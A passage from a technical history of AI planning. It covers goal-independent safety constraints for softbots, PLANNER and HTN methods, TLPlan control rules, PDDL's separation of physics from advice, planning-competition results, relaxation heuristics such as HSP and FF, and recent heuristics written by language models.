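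Any planner of the right type can enforce Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints, but the rule about tape backups makes sense only on a computer with tapes. There, a user can write the rule once and then ask the softbot to free disk space, print a file or rename one. Weld and Etzioni saw this reuse as an advantage over making a reactive agent safe by engineering how it interacts with its environment, because designers would have to redo that work for each goal and for users with different ideas of harm. Most of what the goal formula omits can therefore stay in place when the goal changes, but moving the agent from a computer to a kitchen requires new rules as well as a new action model.

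Some of the content does depend on the goal. Weld and Etzioni pointed out that making an omelet means breaking eggs, so a rule that protects eggs would prevent it. They considered asking the agent to break as few eggs as possible, but it might then have to examine every plan to find the one that breaks the fewest. The backup rule has exceptions too. A user who wants to erase a confidential file without keeping a copy on tape has to suspend the rule first, or the softbot will refuse.

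## Where search advice was written down

Weld and Etzioni's rules determined what a softbot had to protect. Planners also needed rules about what to try, because general-purpose search was too slow. In *Automatic Problem Solving*, Sacerdoti judged that the early programs' general strategies could not in practice solve problems of any significant complexity. Many researchers therefore wrote search control knowledge by hand. Where they put it affected how much of it was still useful after the goal changed.

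### Facts stored as procedures

At MIT, Carl Hewitt designed PLANNER, a programming language in which a general fact is written as a procedure that runs when a certain kind of goal appears. Sussman, Terry Winograd and Eugene Charniak implemented part of it as Micro-Planner. Winograd used Micro-Planner for a program that understood English, which he described in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971).

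Sussman and Winograd (1972), in *Micro-Planner Reference Manual*, began with an old kind of syllogism: Turing is human, all humans are fallible, so Turing is fallible. Micro-Planner stores "Turing is human" as a plain database entry, but "all humans are fallible" becomes a procedure:

- When the goal is to show that X is fallible, set up the goal of showing that X is human.

If a user asks whether Turing is fallible, Micro-Planner finds no entry that directly answers the question. It then looks for a procedure whose label matches the goal, runs it and finds the entry it needs.

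Suppose the database also lists Socrates as human and Greek, and the user asks for a fallible Greek. Micro-Planner checks the two conditions in order. It may first show that Turing is fallible but fail to show that he is Greek. It then goes back to its most recent choice, tries Socrates instead and succeeds.

The general fact that humans are fallible could also become a procedure that runs whenever someone adds a human to the database and records that this person is fallible. Sussman and Winograd saw no logical difference between the two versions but a tremendous practical one. Drawing conclusions early saves work later, but a program that drew all of them would fill its database with trivia, such as the fact that each person has a spleen. A procedure, unlike a declarative sentence, specifies how to use the fact it expresses, so the programmer has to decide that in advance.

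Programmers could also attach a recommendation list to a goal, naming the procedures to try first or the only ones to try. Sussman and Winograd compared this to how a good teacher helps a class understand a theory instead of just giving them the axioms.

Recommendation lists and procedures both depend on the goal. A recommendation list is part of a particular goal statement, so it disappears when someone replaces that statement. A procedure remains, but it runs only for the kind of goal it is labeled for. Suppose we learn that Zeus is infallible and ask whether he is human. The sentence "all humans are fallible" implies that he isn't, but the procedure for showing that someone is fallible never runs, so someone has to write another procedure to reach that conclusion.

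### Conniving and logic

Sussman and McDermott's *Why Conniving is Better than Planning* (1972) argued that PLANNER's automatic backtracking encouraged inefficient algorithms, hid what was happening from the user and offered operations with impressive names that overstated what they did.

Suppose a user asks Micro-Planner to find a fallible Greek in a database of 1,000 humans, and Socrates, the only Greek, comes last. If the fallibility condition comes first, Micro-Planner shows that all 1,000 are fallible and rejects 999 for not being Greek. If the programmer puts the Greek condition first, Micro-Planner has to consider only Socrates. The answer is the same either way, so the user may never notice the wasted work.

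Their alternative, the language CONNIVER, gave programmers more direct control of the search. In an earlier version of the memo, *Why Conniving is Better*, Sussman also pointed out that a language's designer makes some algorithms harder to write than others by choosing its basic operations. A language can therefore encourage some ways of solving a problem even if it has no explicit place for advice.

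*Algorithm = Logic + Control* (Kowalski, 1979) divides an algorithm into a logic part, which contains the facts that determine which answers are correct, and a control part, which determines how the program uses those facts. Kowalski thought that Hewitt's case for PLANNER, usually taken as an argument against logic, could equally support having both parts. He credited Pat Hayes with first proposing that computation is controlled deduction. Vaughan Pratt made a similar proposal in the 1970s, dividing programs into facts and heuristics so that programmers could change the control part freely.

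On this view, both Micro-Planner procedures come from one sentence. One uses it backward from a goal, the other forward from a new fact. Choosing between them and checking for Greeks first are both control decisions. Someone who replaces the goal can keep the sentence and choose again how to use it.

The separation works well as long as the control part doesn't change which answers the program can find. But a recommendation to try only certain procedures may exclude the one that would have worked, and then the program fails to reach a goal that its facts imply. Micro-Planner programs could also add and erase facts as they ran, much as STRIPS did, so the order of steps affected which facts were available as well as how long the program took.

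### Tasks and methods

Other researchers wrote advice as standard ways of doing things. *DARPA Santa Cruz Workshop on Planning*, a report edited by Swartout, traces hierarchical planning to dissatisfaction with linear planners such as STRIPS and HACKER. It suggests that the relation between tasks and subtasks was perhaps the most important idea to come out of this work.

A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner starts with a task to carry out, whereas STRIPS starts with a condition to make true. Each method gives a way to break a task into smaller tasks, and the planner keeps applying methods until only ordinary actions are left.

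Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, give a planning problem that we can use to see how this works. A briefcase is at home with a paycheck inside, and a dictionary is also at home. The available actions are putting something in the briefcase, taking something out and moving the briefcase with everything in it. The user wants the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home. An HTN planner could use these methods:

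- To carry x from p to q: clear out everything except x, put x in the briefcase, and move the briefcase from p to q.
- To clear out everything except x, if something else is inside: take that thing out, then clear out everything except x.
- To clear out everything except x, if nothing else is inside: do nothing.

The user asks the planner to carry the dictionary from home to the office. It breaks the task down as follows:

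1. Carry the dictionary from home to the office.
2. Clear out everything except the dictionary; put the dictionary in; move the briefcase.
3. Take the paycheck out; clear out everything except the dictionary; put the dictionary in; move the briefcase.
4. Take the paycheck out; put the dictionary in; move the briefcase.

This takes almost no search. The method empties the briefcase first, so the paycheck stays at home even though the user's request didn't mention it.

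Suppose the user wants both the dictionary and the paycheck at the office. An ordinary planner, given this goal as a formula, can achieve it in two steps by putting the dictionary in the briefcase, which already contains the paycheck, and moving the briefcase. The HTN user instead requests two carrying tasks. If the dictionary goes first, that task takes the paycheck out and leaves the briefcase at the office, and no method brings the briefcase back for the paycheck. Reversing the order leaves the dictionary behind. The HTN planner therefore fails, although its actions are sufficient to reach the goal, and someone has to write a new method for carrying several things together.

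A method can also contain something the user cares about for its own sake. If the office requires people to clear out their briefcases before leaving home, doing so is part of what counts as success. Ghallab and colleagues give a more serious example, a compound task that clears friendly forces from an area and then shells it. The condition that no friendly units remain applies to shelling only within this task, so someone who writes a new method that includes shelling has to remember to add it again.

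### A control rule that refers to the goal

TLPlan, which Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza described in 2000, kept the usual goal formula and action model. It searched forward from the initial state and added rules in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "in the next state". The planner abandons any branch that breaks a rule. One of the rules for the blocks world, slightly simplified, is:

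always, for every block x: clear(x) ∧ ¬good(x) → next ¬∃y on(y, x)

A block is good if neither it nor any block beneath it still has to move to reach the goal. The rule is never to put a block on a stack that the planner will have to take apart. In the three-block problem, where the goal is A on B and B on C, the rule removes most of the choices along the shortest plan.

| Arrangement | Possible moves | Moves the rule allows |
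|---|---|---|
| C on A; A and B on the table | 3 | C to the table |
| All three on the table | 6 | B onto C; A onto C |
| B on C; A and C on the table | 3 | A onto B; B to the table |

The rule leaves five of the 12 moves, and other rules can remove the two bad ones among them. With enough rules like this, a planner hardly has to search. A tutorial slide, *Conjunctive vs. Disjunctive planners*, mentions TLPlan beating planners of a rival type on problems with 800 blocks.

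Because the definition of "good" refers to the goal, TLPlan can determine which blocks are good for any tower the user requests. This advice therefore works for new goals much better than the method for carrying one object does.

The rule assumes that only the final arrangement matters. Suppose the user also wants C to be on B at some point before the tower is finished. The planner could move C onto B first, but the rule forbids this because B still has to move. B becomes good only once it is on C, and then C can't be on B. With this rule, TLPlan can never satisfy the new goal, even though the actions allow it.

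### "Physics, not advice"

A committee chaired by Drew McDermott produced the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) as a common language for the first International Planning Competition, in 1998, so that different planners could attempt the same problems. Ghallab and colleagues, who wrote its manual, intended it to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning its predicates, possible actions, their effects and the structure of compound actions. They left out "advice" about which actions to use for which goals, and acknowledged that this gave the notation an "almost perverse aura of neutrality". Most planners still needed advice, so the committee expected nearly all of them to require their own extensions to the language.

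Fox and Long (2003) explain in *PDDL2.1* that the language also separates the actions from the particular objects, initial facts and goal. So a user can combine one description of the actions with many goals.

The committee suggested a way to attach advice to any PDDL expression without changing its meaning, so that other planners could ignore the advice. In the briefcase example, they labeled an object's arrival at a new place as a primary effect of moving the briefcase, and its departure from the old place as a side effect. A planner could then decide to move the briefcase to get the dictionary to the office, but not just to get something out of the house. STRIPS could have used a similar label, since it considered pushing a box whenever the robot needed to be somewhere else. But if the user's only goal is to get the paycheck out of the house, a planner that follows the briefcase advice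 never considers moving the briefcase.

For the 2002 competition, Fox and Long extended PDDL into PDDL2.1 while trying to follow McDermott's maxim, "physics, not advice". They conceded that no model is purely physics, because every model simplifies the world in ways that can influence how a planner uses it. In PDDL2.1, for example, an action for flying at a chosen altitude can only take its altitude from a finite set of numbers. Fox and Long had a philosophical reason for this limit, that numbers are not objects in the world, but also a practical one. Many planners listed every possible action before searching, so the list had to be finite.

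The committee had classed the structure of compound actions as physics, but this part of PDDL never succeeded. Fox and Long attributed the failure to deep differences among hierarchical planners. Their domain descriptions often included goal agendas and other structures that concerned solutions more than the behavior of the domain.

### Paying for advice

In 1998 the planning competition's organizers allowed teams to add search advice by hand, but none of the five planners used any. Some planners did in 2000, when the competition separated them from the fully automatic ones. *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (Long and Fox, 2003) analyzes the 2002 results, which included three planners with hand-written advice: TLPlan; TALplanner, which used rules similar to TLPlan's; and SHOP2, an HTN planner. Their teams had about two months to study the domains, write the advice and test it.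 The automatic planners received only the PDDL files, and most used heuristics computed from the goal and the action model.

| Planner | Hand-written advice | Problems solved | Problems attempted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLPlan | rules | 894 | 894 | 100% |
| TALplanner | rules | 610 | 610 | 100% |
| SHOP2 | methods | 899 | 904 | 99% |
| LPG | none | 372 | 428 | 87% |
| FF | none | 237 | 284 | 83% |
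| MIPS | none | 331 | 508 | 65% |

The success rates aren't directly comparable, because the teams chose which tracks to enter and the organizers provided additional large problems for the planners with hand-written advice. FF also attempted 76 of those problems and solved 70.

Long and Fox compared two planners' speeds by dividing each planner's time by the pair's average, using only problems that both had solved. A score of 1 means equal speed, and a lower score is faster. On the basic STRIPS problems, TLPlan averaged 0.55 and FF averaged 1.45. On problems where actions take time, TLPlan averaged 0.1 and LPG 1.9, which suggests TLPlan was more than ten times as fast. Some of that gap probably arose because Long and Fox used the version of LPG that kept running to find better plans.

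The advice did not consistently improve the plans. On the simpler problems with timed actions, LPG's plans were consistently better than TLPlan's. In several domains, TLPlan's usual rules seemed to exclude only states that a heuristic like FF's would have excluded anyway, and Long and Fox left open why TLPlan was faster.

The competition's organizers had hoped to measure how much work it took to write the search advice, but found no useful way to. One competitor said that less preparation time would have made the results significantly worse. The scores of TLPlan, TALplanner and SHOP2 therefore reflect both the programs and the work of the people who tuned them for each domain.

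The organizers emphasized breadth and gave separate prizes to automatic planners and planners with hand-written advice. LPG won the first for best performance, and TLPlan won the second. From 2004 the main tracks were for fully automatic planners, and a dedicated track for HTN planners was added only in 2020. The community chose to reward planners that could take on a new domain without human help, even though they solved fewer problems. This was reasonable if the aim was domain independence, and it avoided comparing programs whose developers had done unknown amounts of work on each domain. A later track tested planners that learned their own control knowledge.

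A set of 20 satellite problems from 2002 shows that hand-written advice could do more than save time. The goal formulas were almost trivial and mostly required each satellite to end up pointing at a particular target. The organizers scored plans by how much data the satellites collected, a measure included in the problem files. FF found short plans that achieved the stated goals but collected no data. With careful adjustments, MIPS collected some. TLPlan and SHOP2 collected far more, which Long and Fox attributed to the knowledge people had given them. The advice therefore supplied part of the objective, because it directed the planners toward collecting data, which the goal formulas did not require.

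### Turning a preference into actions

PDDL3, the language of the 2006 competition, let users constrain the whole course of a plan. They could now require that C be on B at some point. IPC-5's official description, *PDDL3.0*, states that hard constraints of this kind can express "control knowledge or restrictions on the valid plans".

Suppose that in the three-block problem, a user writes that B must be on C before A is on B. This could be advice to build from the bottom or a real requirement, and the file looks the same in both cases. The order might be required, for example, because someone wants to inspect the lower blocks before the last one goes on.

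PDDL3 also introduced preferences, which a plan may violate at a price. In 2009, Emil Keyder and Héctor Geffner showed that a planner with no special support for preferences about the final state can handle them, as long as it can minimize the total cost of actions. Suppose the dictionary must end up at the office, each action costs 1, and having the paycheck at home at the end is worth 5 to the user. Their method rewrites the problem roughly as follows:

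- Add a new fact, "settled", and include it in the goal.
- Add a free action, "finish", which makes all the original actions impossible from then on.
- Add a free action, "collect", which makes "settled" true. It is possible only after "finish", and only if the paycheck is at home.
- Add an action, "forgo", which also makes "settled" true but costs 5. It is possible only after "finish", and only if the paycheck is not at home.

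The planner can now compare two ways of reaching the goal.

| Original actions | Added actions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take the paycheck out; put the dictionary in; move the briefcase | finish; collect | 3 |
| Put the dictionary in; move the briefcase | finish; forgo | 2 + 5 = 7 |

The planner chooses the first plan. If the preference were worth only 0.5, the second plan would cost 2.5 and the paycheck would go to the office. The "finish" action is necessary because the paycheck starts at home. Without that action, the planner could collect first and then carry the paycheck to the office, for a total cost of 2.

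The method also helped with the search. Keyder and Geffner found that ordinary cost-minimizing planners did better on rewritten problems from the 2008 competition than specialized planners did on the originals.

The rewritten goal requires the dictionary to be at the office and "settled" to be true. It no longer specifies where the paycheck should be. That preference is now in the requirements of two artificial actions and the penalty for using one of them, so changing it requires editing the action model.

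### Where the line is

Programmers can also write search advice into the action model. They could turn TLPlan's rule into a requirement that a block may move onto another block only if the destination is good. This requirement would appear beside the one that the destination be clear, in the same notation. The two differ in what would happen if someone deleted them.

| Requirement | Likely result of deleting it |
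|---|---|
| The destination block must be clear | The plan may fail when the robot tries it |
| The destination block must be good | The search takes longer |
| C must be on B at some point | The plan may work but not be what the user wanted |

These results depend on the blocks, the search and the user, so the line between physics, advice and goals depends on the problem. The notation determines where people can write each of them and how easily others can later tell them apart. PDDL's maxim was useful because it encouraged people to leave advice out of the action model, but a syntax check can't show whether they did.

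Whether a rule is only advice can also depend on the goal. When the goal is an ordinary tower, deleting the rule about good blocks only slows the search. But if the user also wants C to be on B at some point, the goal can be reached only if the rule is deleted. Nothing in the rule shows which goals it is safe for, so someone who replaces the goal has to check the rule again.

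## Heuristics computed from the goal and the action model

People wrote TLPlan's rules by hand, but from the mid-1990s several planners computed their search guidance from the goal and the action model. These planners are the best evidence that people can keep goals, actions and search separate. *Knowledge Engineering in Planning* (2017), a tutorial from ICAPS, the field's main conference, presents a logical separation between the planning program and the domain model as the main assumption of domain-independent planning.

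The planner guides its search with a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance from a state to the goal. It computes this estimate for each state it could reach next and explores the states with the lowest estimates first.

### Rebuilding the subgoals after every action

McDermott's (1996) *A Heuristic Estimator for Means-Ends Analysis in Planning* addresses a difficulty that GPS and STRIPS shared. Often no action is both possible now and directly relevant to the goal, so those programs carried a growing hierarchy of subgoals through the search. McDermott's planner, Unpop, builds its hierarchy by working back from the goal until it reaches actions that are immediately possible. It takes one of them, discards the hierarchy and builds another from the new situation. Unpop estimates the remaining effort by counting the actions in the hierarchy.

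The main test was a grid of intersections, some of them locked, where a robot needed keys of the right shape to get through. One task was to bring a diamond-shaped key to a particular intersection, which takes at least 43 steps. Unpop's first estimate was 36. The hierarchy behind that estimate contained about 730 facts and took 25 seconds to build, which seems a long time for a single step. But the hierarchy grows with the number of facts, and n facts can combine into 2^n situations. McDermott counted 16 million possible situations for the robot and two of the keys alone.

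Unpop did use some advice. A constraint written for this domain, mentioned in a footnote, made the program consider only keys as things to pick up.

### Ignoring what actions undo

*Planning as heuristic search* (Bonet and Geffner, 2001) describes HSP, a planner that gets its estimate from a delete relaxation. This is the same planning problem with every delete list emptied, so that actions never make a true fact false. In the relaxed blocks world, moving C from A to the table clears A and puts C on the table, but C also stays on A. The relaxed problem is much easier to solve because no action can undo another.

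Every real plan also works in the relaxed problem, so the shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real one. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is still NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. HSP therefore uses an approximation. It gives each fact p a cost:

- cost(p) = 0 if p is already true
- otherwise, cost(p) = 1 + the total cost of an action's requirements, using whichever action that makes p true has the lowest total

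The estimate for a state is the sum of the costs of the goal facts. In the three-block problem, C starts on A, and the goal is A on B and B on C. B can move onto C at once, so on(B, C) has cost 1. C can also move off A at once, so clear(A) has cost 1. Moving A onto B requires A to be clear, so on(A, B) has cost 1 + 1 = 2. The estimate is 2 + 1 = 3, which happens to be the true distance.

The next table compares this estimate with two others: the number of goal facts still false and the length of the shortest relaxed plan.

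| State | Unmet goal facts | HSP's sum | Shortest relaxed plan | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After C to the table | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After C onto B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| After B onto C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Counting unmet goal facts favors putting B on C, the worst move, but both relaxed estimates favor moving C to the table, the best one.

After B moves onto C, the relaxed estimate is 3, but reaching the goal takes four moves. The relaxed plan moves B to the table, C to the table and A onto B. It leaves out the fourth move, which puts B back on C, because nothing gets undone in the relaxed problem and B still counts as being on C. Even so, 3 is higher than 2, so the planner makes the right choice.

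### Replacing the goal

Suppose the user now wants C on B and B on A. They need to edit only a line or two of the PDDL problem file. HSP recomputes its estimate from scratch in every new state, so estimates for the old goal don't affect the new search.

| State | Unmet goal facts | Shortest relaxed plan | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| After C to the table | 2 | 2 | 2 |
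| After C onto B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After B onto C | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The goal can therefore be replaced without anyone having to rewrite the guidance. The heuristic estimates differ for each goal, but a fixed procedure derives them, whereas people had to write GPS's table of connections and the HTN planners' methods.

The new guidance is worse than the old, though, because it gives the same estimate to moving C to the table and moving C onto B, when only the first brings the goal closer. A planner that picks the second can recover by moving C to the table next, but its plan then has four moves instead of three. Automatic guidance is available for every goal in the input language, but its quality varies by goal, even with the same three blocks.

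HSP did well without domain-specific advice. In the first round of the 1998 planning competition, it solved 82 of 140 problems, while its three rivals in the same track solved 63 or 64 each. It was slower than most of them and often found longer plans. In the second round, IPP solved 11 problems and HSP solved 9. Bonet and Geffner acknowledged that the best general planners were still well behind programs built for a single puzzle.

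### FF and Fast Downward

HSP's sum treats the parts of a goal as independent, so it can count a shared step twice. After C moves onto B in the original problem, both goal facts need B to be clear again. HSP counts that clearing step twice and estimates four moves, although three are enough. FF, described in *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001), constructs a relaxed plan and counts its actions, so it can count the shared step once. Because actions in a relaxed plan never undo anything, FF can construct one without backtracking, in polynomial time, although the plan may not be the shortest.

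FF also uses the relaxed plan to decide which actions to try first. Before searching, it works out an order for the goal facts, whereas the user of a linear planner had to supply a good one. During the search, it abandons branches where it seems to have achieved a goal fact too early. FF outperformed every other fully automatic planner at the 2000 competition.

Fast Downward, which won the classical track in 2004, gets guidance from the same input in a different way. It first translates the true-or-false facts into variables with several possible values (Helmert, *The Fast Downward Planning System*, 2006). In the blocks world, "what C is on" could be one variable with the values A, B and table, which makes it explicit that C can't be in two places. The planner's original heuristic used a graph of which variables depend on which others, rather than simply ignoring the harmful effects of actions.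 Fast Downward later became a common base for other planners, including the winners of every track in 2023.

### Where the estimates mislead

No procedure of this kind can work well on every problem, unless some widely held beliefs about computation are false. Hoffmann and Nebel cite Tom Bylander's 1994 result that planning is PSPACE-complete even in its simplest form, which makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. But in almost all the benchmark domains then in use, a program could in principle find some plan in polynomial time, and Hoffmann and Nebel designed FF to exploit whatever made those domains easy. They developed it by watching how it did on eight such domains, including the blocks world, and said that this biased the design toward them. FF accepts any goal and action model in its language, but its designers' experience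 of particular domains influenced which ones it handles well.

Spanner is a domain where the delete relaxation fails badly. A worker walks down a one-way corridor to a gate, picking up spanners on the way, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. In a small case, two spanners are beside the worker and two loose nuts are at the gate, one step away. In the relaxed problem, a spanner remains usable after tightening a nut, so one is enough for both nuts.

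| State | Shortest relaxed plan | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| Both spanners on the ground | 4 | 5 |
| One picked up | 3 | 4 |
| Both picked up | 3 | 3 |
| One picked up, worker at the gate | 2 | no plan exists |

With one spanner in hand, the worker can pick up the other or walk to the gate. The relaxed estimate favors walking, which makes the goal unreachable. A planner that stores the alternatives can go back, but larger problems contain many such dead ends. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested six standard heuristics on 90 Spanner problems. Search with each heuristic solved 30, the same number as search without guidance.

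The three-block example also makes counting unmet goal facts look worse than it is. Across eight domains and 720 problems, Corrêa and colleagues found that counting solved 294 and FF's heuristic 295, using the same search in Fast Downward. In the blocks world, counting solved 32 of 90 and FF's heuristic 27. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, found a wider gap on the same kind of test, with counting solving 334 problems and FF's heuristic 350. Counting's speed may explain why the gap wasn't even wider. It is so quick that its failed searches mostly ran out of memory from storing too many states, while FF's mostly ran out of time. A better estimate helps only if the planner saves more time by avoiding bad states than it spends computing the estimate.

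### The same problem in a different order

A planner's performance can depend on the order in which the file lists the actions, as well as on the goal and the actions themselves. Howe and Dahlman (2002), in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, tested 13 versions of seven planners, including HSP. They took problems from the 2000 competition and made ten variants of each by randomly reordering the actions and the requirements within each action, which gave 4,510 problem files in all. The variants were logically equivalent, yet every planner solved some variants of a problem and failed on others. The least sensitive planners did this on 3–4% of the problems, and the most sensitive on about 40%.

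They also asked developers which domains they had used while building their planners. Eight of the nine planners they could check did significantly better on those domains than on the rest. Excluding runs that hit the time limit, one planner solved 113 of its 133 development problems but only 328 of 1,248 others. This doesn't prove the planners were overfitted, because the developers' lists were short and probably incomplete, and developers may tend to choose easier domains. But it is consistent with what Hoffmann and Nebel said about FF.

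Vallati, Hutter and colleagues (2015), in *On the Effective Configuration of Planning Domain Models*, looked for good orders instead of sampling random ones. For each of six planners and seven domains, an automatic tuning program spent up to five days rearranging the domain file. It could reorder the actions, the declared predicates, and the facts in each action's requirements and effects. Vallati and colleagues then tested the result on about 50 new problems per domain.

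| Planner and domain | Solved with the original order | Solved with the tuned order |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, Tetris | 16.7% | 51.9% |
| LPG, Matching-Bw (a blocks-world variant) | 58.0% | 78.0% |
| Yahsp3, Depots | 87.8% | 100% |
| Mercury, Depots | 4.1% | 4.1% |

These are some of the larger gains, plus one case with no change. In three of the seven domains, reordering changed which planner performed best. Bad orders hurt performance less than good orders helped it. When Vallati and colleagues tuned two domains to make the planners slow, the share of problems solved fell by only 2 percentage points from the original.

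They attributed the effect of order to how planners break ties. With the replaced goal in the three-block problem, for example, two first moves have the same estimate, so a planner may take whichever its file lists first. In Depots, where trucks carry crates between places, Yahsp3 did best when the file listed loading early and dropping late, roughly the order in which a plan uses them. The file's order therefore acted as search control knowledge, even though PDDL gives it no meaning.

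Neither experiment rearranged the goal or changed what counted as a solution. They show that even when a goal is replaceable, the planner's chance of reaching it can depend on details nobody considered part of the problem.

### Heuristics written by language models

Since 2025, researchers have used language models to write heuristics as program code. Corrêa and colleagues gave a model the PDDL file for a domain, two example problems and sample heuristics for two other domains. They asked it for 25 Python heuristics, tested them on training problems and kept the one that solved the most. The planner then used that heuristic on new and mostly much larger problems, without consulting the model again. A bad heuristic can waste time but can't produce an invalid plan, because the search still applies the real actions and tests for the real goal.

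| Heuristic | Planner | Problems solved, of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pyperplan (Python) | 120 |
| FF's | Pyperplan | 243 |
| FF's | Fast Downward (C++) | 295 |
| HSP's sum | Fast Downward | 324 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Pyperplan | 373 |

DeepSeek R1's heuristics did better overall, even though they ran in a slow planner written for teaching. They cost about 77 cents per domain. They solved 70 of the 90 Spanner problems but only 4 in Floortile, where FF's heuristic solved 10 in the same planner.

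This does bring domain-specific knowledge back. R1's heuristic for the blocks world adds 1 for every misplaced block and 2 for every block on top of it, which would be meaningless in Spanner. But it takes the goal as an input, as TLPlan's rule did. Suppose a block counts as misplaced only if the goal specifies where it should be. The heuristic then gives these scores to the three possible first moves:

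| First move | A on B, B on C | C on B, B on A |
|---|---|---|
| C to the table | 2 | 2 |
| C onto B | 4 | 3 |
| B onto C | 5 | 4 |

It ranks the moves correctly for both goals, including the one where the relaxed estimates tied. The knowledge is specific to stacking blocks, but not to a particular tower. It could still fail on a less typical goal. If the user only wants A to be clear, the goal doesn't specify a position for any block, so a heuristic based only on misplaced blocks has nothing to count. The relaxed estimate works for this goal.

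TLPlan's rule had the same weakness. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the language model state its assumptions. The system looks for the shortest plan, which requires a heuristic that never overestimates the distance to the goal. The model writes the heuristic and a proof that it never overestimates, and the proof assistant Lean checks the proof. The model also writes tests for whatever the proof assumes about a problem's objects, initial state and goal. LeanPlan runs these tests before searching and does not use the heuristic if any fail. Someone who replaces the goal therefore finds out before the search starts whether the heuristic still applies.

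For Spanner, LeanPlan's heuristic adds the number of loose nuts, the number of spanners the worker still needs to pick up and the distance to the gate. In the small example above, this gives the true distances of 5, 4 and 3. It also classifies a worker at the gate with one spanner and two loose nuts as stuck. Using heuristics and proofs written by GPT-5.6 Sol, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition problems, while Scorpion, a leading general planner, solved 221.

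Language models can also improve the general heuristics. Gestrin and Seipp had models repeatedly rewrite a heuristic meant for any domain, keeping the versions that did well on training problems. The best version solved 368 of 720 problems in domains not used to develop it, while HSP's sum, the strongest of 19 existing heuristics, solved 352. The new heuristic is a variant of FF's that adds penalties, for example when several actions in the relaxed plan change the same variable. The models were not shown FF's method in that run, so Gestrin and Seipp concluded that the models had memorized it.

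Memorization could explain some of the domain-specific results too, because the competition domains are public. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) reports good results in five of seven domains, but doesn't establish how much the models' earlier exposure to the benchmarks contributed. Disguising the names in a domain file is one way to test this. According to *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a guide for users, planners ignore the meaning of predicate names, so renaming "clear" to "p7" shouldn't affect FF's estimates. Renaming can affect language models more. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which had models write plans directly, GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems with ordinary names and none with disguised ones. LeanPlan's developers also tested it on three new, unpublished domains, where it solved 67 of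 270 problems and Scorpion solved 51, a lead that prior exposure to the domains can't explain.

A heuristic for one domain is not domain-independent, because each new domain needs its own. But the process that generates it needs no human expert and accepts any domain file in the supported part of PDDL. Planners are using domain knowledge again, but the system now generates it once per domain, much as FF computed its estimates once per state.

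This also leaves less work for the search. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) sought heuristics that let a planner reach the goal without backtracking, by always moving to a neighboring state with a lower value. Whenever a heuristic left the planner stuck on a training problem, they showed the language model the state where this happened and asked for a new version. This took 3.4 attempts per domain on average, and the finished heuristics also avoided backtracking on almost all of the larger test problems. The planner still receives the goal as a separate input, but it only has to look one move ahead at each step.

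## Search results compiled into fast rules

A language model that writes a heuristic does its work before the planner starts, so the planner has little left to search. Symbolic programs had been doing something similar since the 1970s by storing the results of their own searches as rules. McCarthy remarked in 1977 that compiling a program, or making a plan, moves information into a form that is faster to use but depends more on context. The goal is part of that context, so a stored rule may work only for the goal the program had when it learned the rule. These programs are the closest historical precedent for learned systems, and people can read their rules.

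*Explanation-Based Learning* (Ellman, 1987) surveys programs that explain why one example worked and then discard whatever the explanation didn't use. In its introductory example, a student watches a teacher play hearts, a card game in which each heart a player takes counts against them. Someone has led the eight of hearts, and the teacher, who holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts, plays the seven. The student reasons that winning the trick would bring unwanted points, that high cards are worth getting rid of, and that the seven is the highest heart sure to lose. The score and the number of tricks played don't matter to this explanation, so the student learns a general rule: when a trick contains hearts, play the highest legal card guaranteed to lose it.

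The explanation includes the goal of avoiding points, but the rule doesn't. In many versions of hearts, a player who takes every penalty card scores nothing, and the other players get the points. A student who attempts this needs to win tricks, so the rule gives bad advice.

### A finished plan as a new action

STRIPS was one of the first planners to learn this way. Fikes and colleagues had it turn finished plans into macro-operators, sequences of actions that the planner can later use as a single action.

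The two-step plan for fetching a box was to go through door 1 and push the box back through it. To generalize this plan, STRIPS replaces the particular rooms, doors and boxes with variables, and makes two variables the same only where the plan requires it. The robot has to push from the room it has just entered, so those two rooms must match. But the plan would still work if the robot pushed the box through a different door into a third room. The macro-operator is therefore:

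- Go through door d from room r to room s.
- Push object b through door e from room s to room t.

STRIPS stores this in a triangular table that shows which facts each step needs and which earlier steps supply them. The planner can use the table to work out what a given part of a plan requires and achieves, then use that part alone. A ten-step plan has 1,023 (2^10 − 1) subsequences, and the planner can get most of the usable ones from the table. Fikes and colleagues imagined a robot that pushes a box to a window, climbs on it to close the window and then turns off a light. If the user next wants a different window closed and a door locked, STRIPS can reuse the steps for closing a window and leave out the light.

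The old goal determined which actions STRIPS joined into a macro-operator, but it isn't a condition for using the macro-operator. STRIPS considers it whenever its effects include something the new goal requires. The description of what the macro-operator does is equally accurate for both goals.

The macro-operator may still slow down the search. Suppose seven actions are possible in every state, and a new goal takes four steps. An exhaustive search covers 7^4, or 2,401, sequences. If the planner has stored seven macro-operators and they reduce the plan to two steps, it covers only 14^2, or 196. But if none of them helps with this goal, it covers 14^4, or 38,416. *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving* (Minton, 1985) described a planner, MORRIS, that dealt with this by saving only plan fragments that it used often or that helped with difficult subproblems. Both criteria depend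 on which goals people have set so far.

### Subgoals that turn into rules

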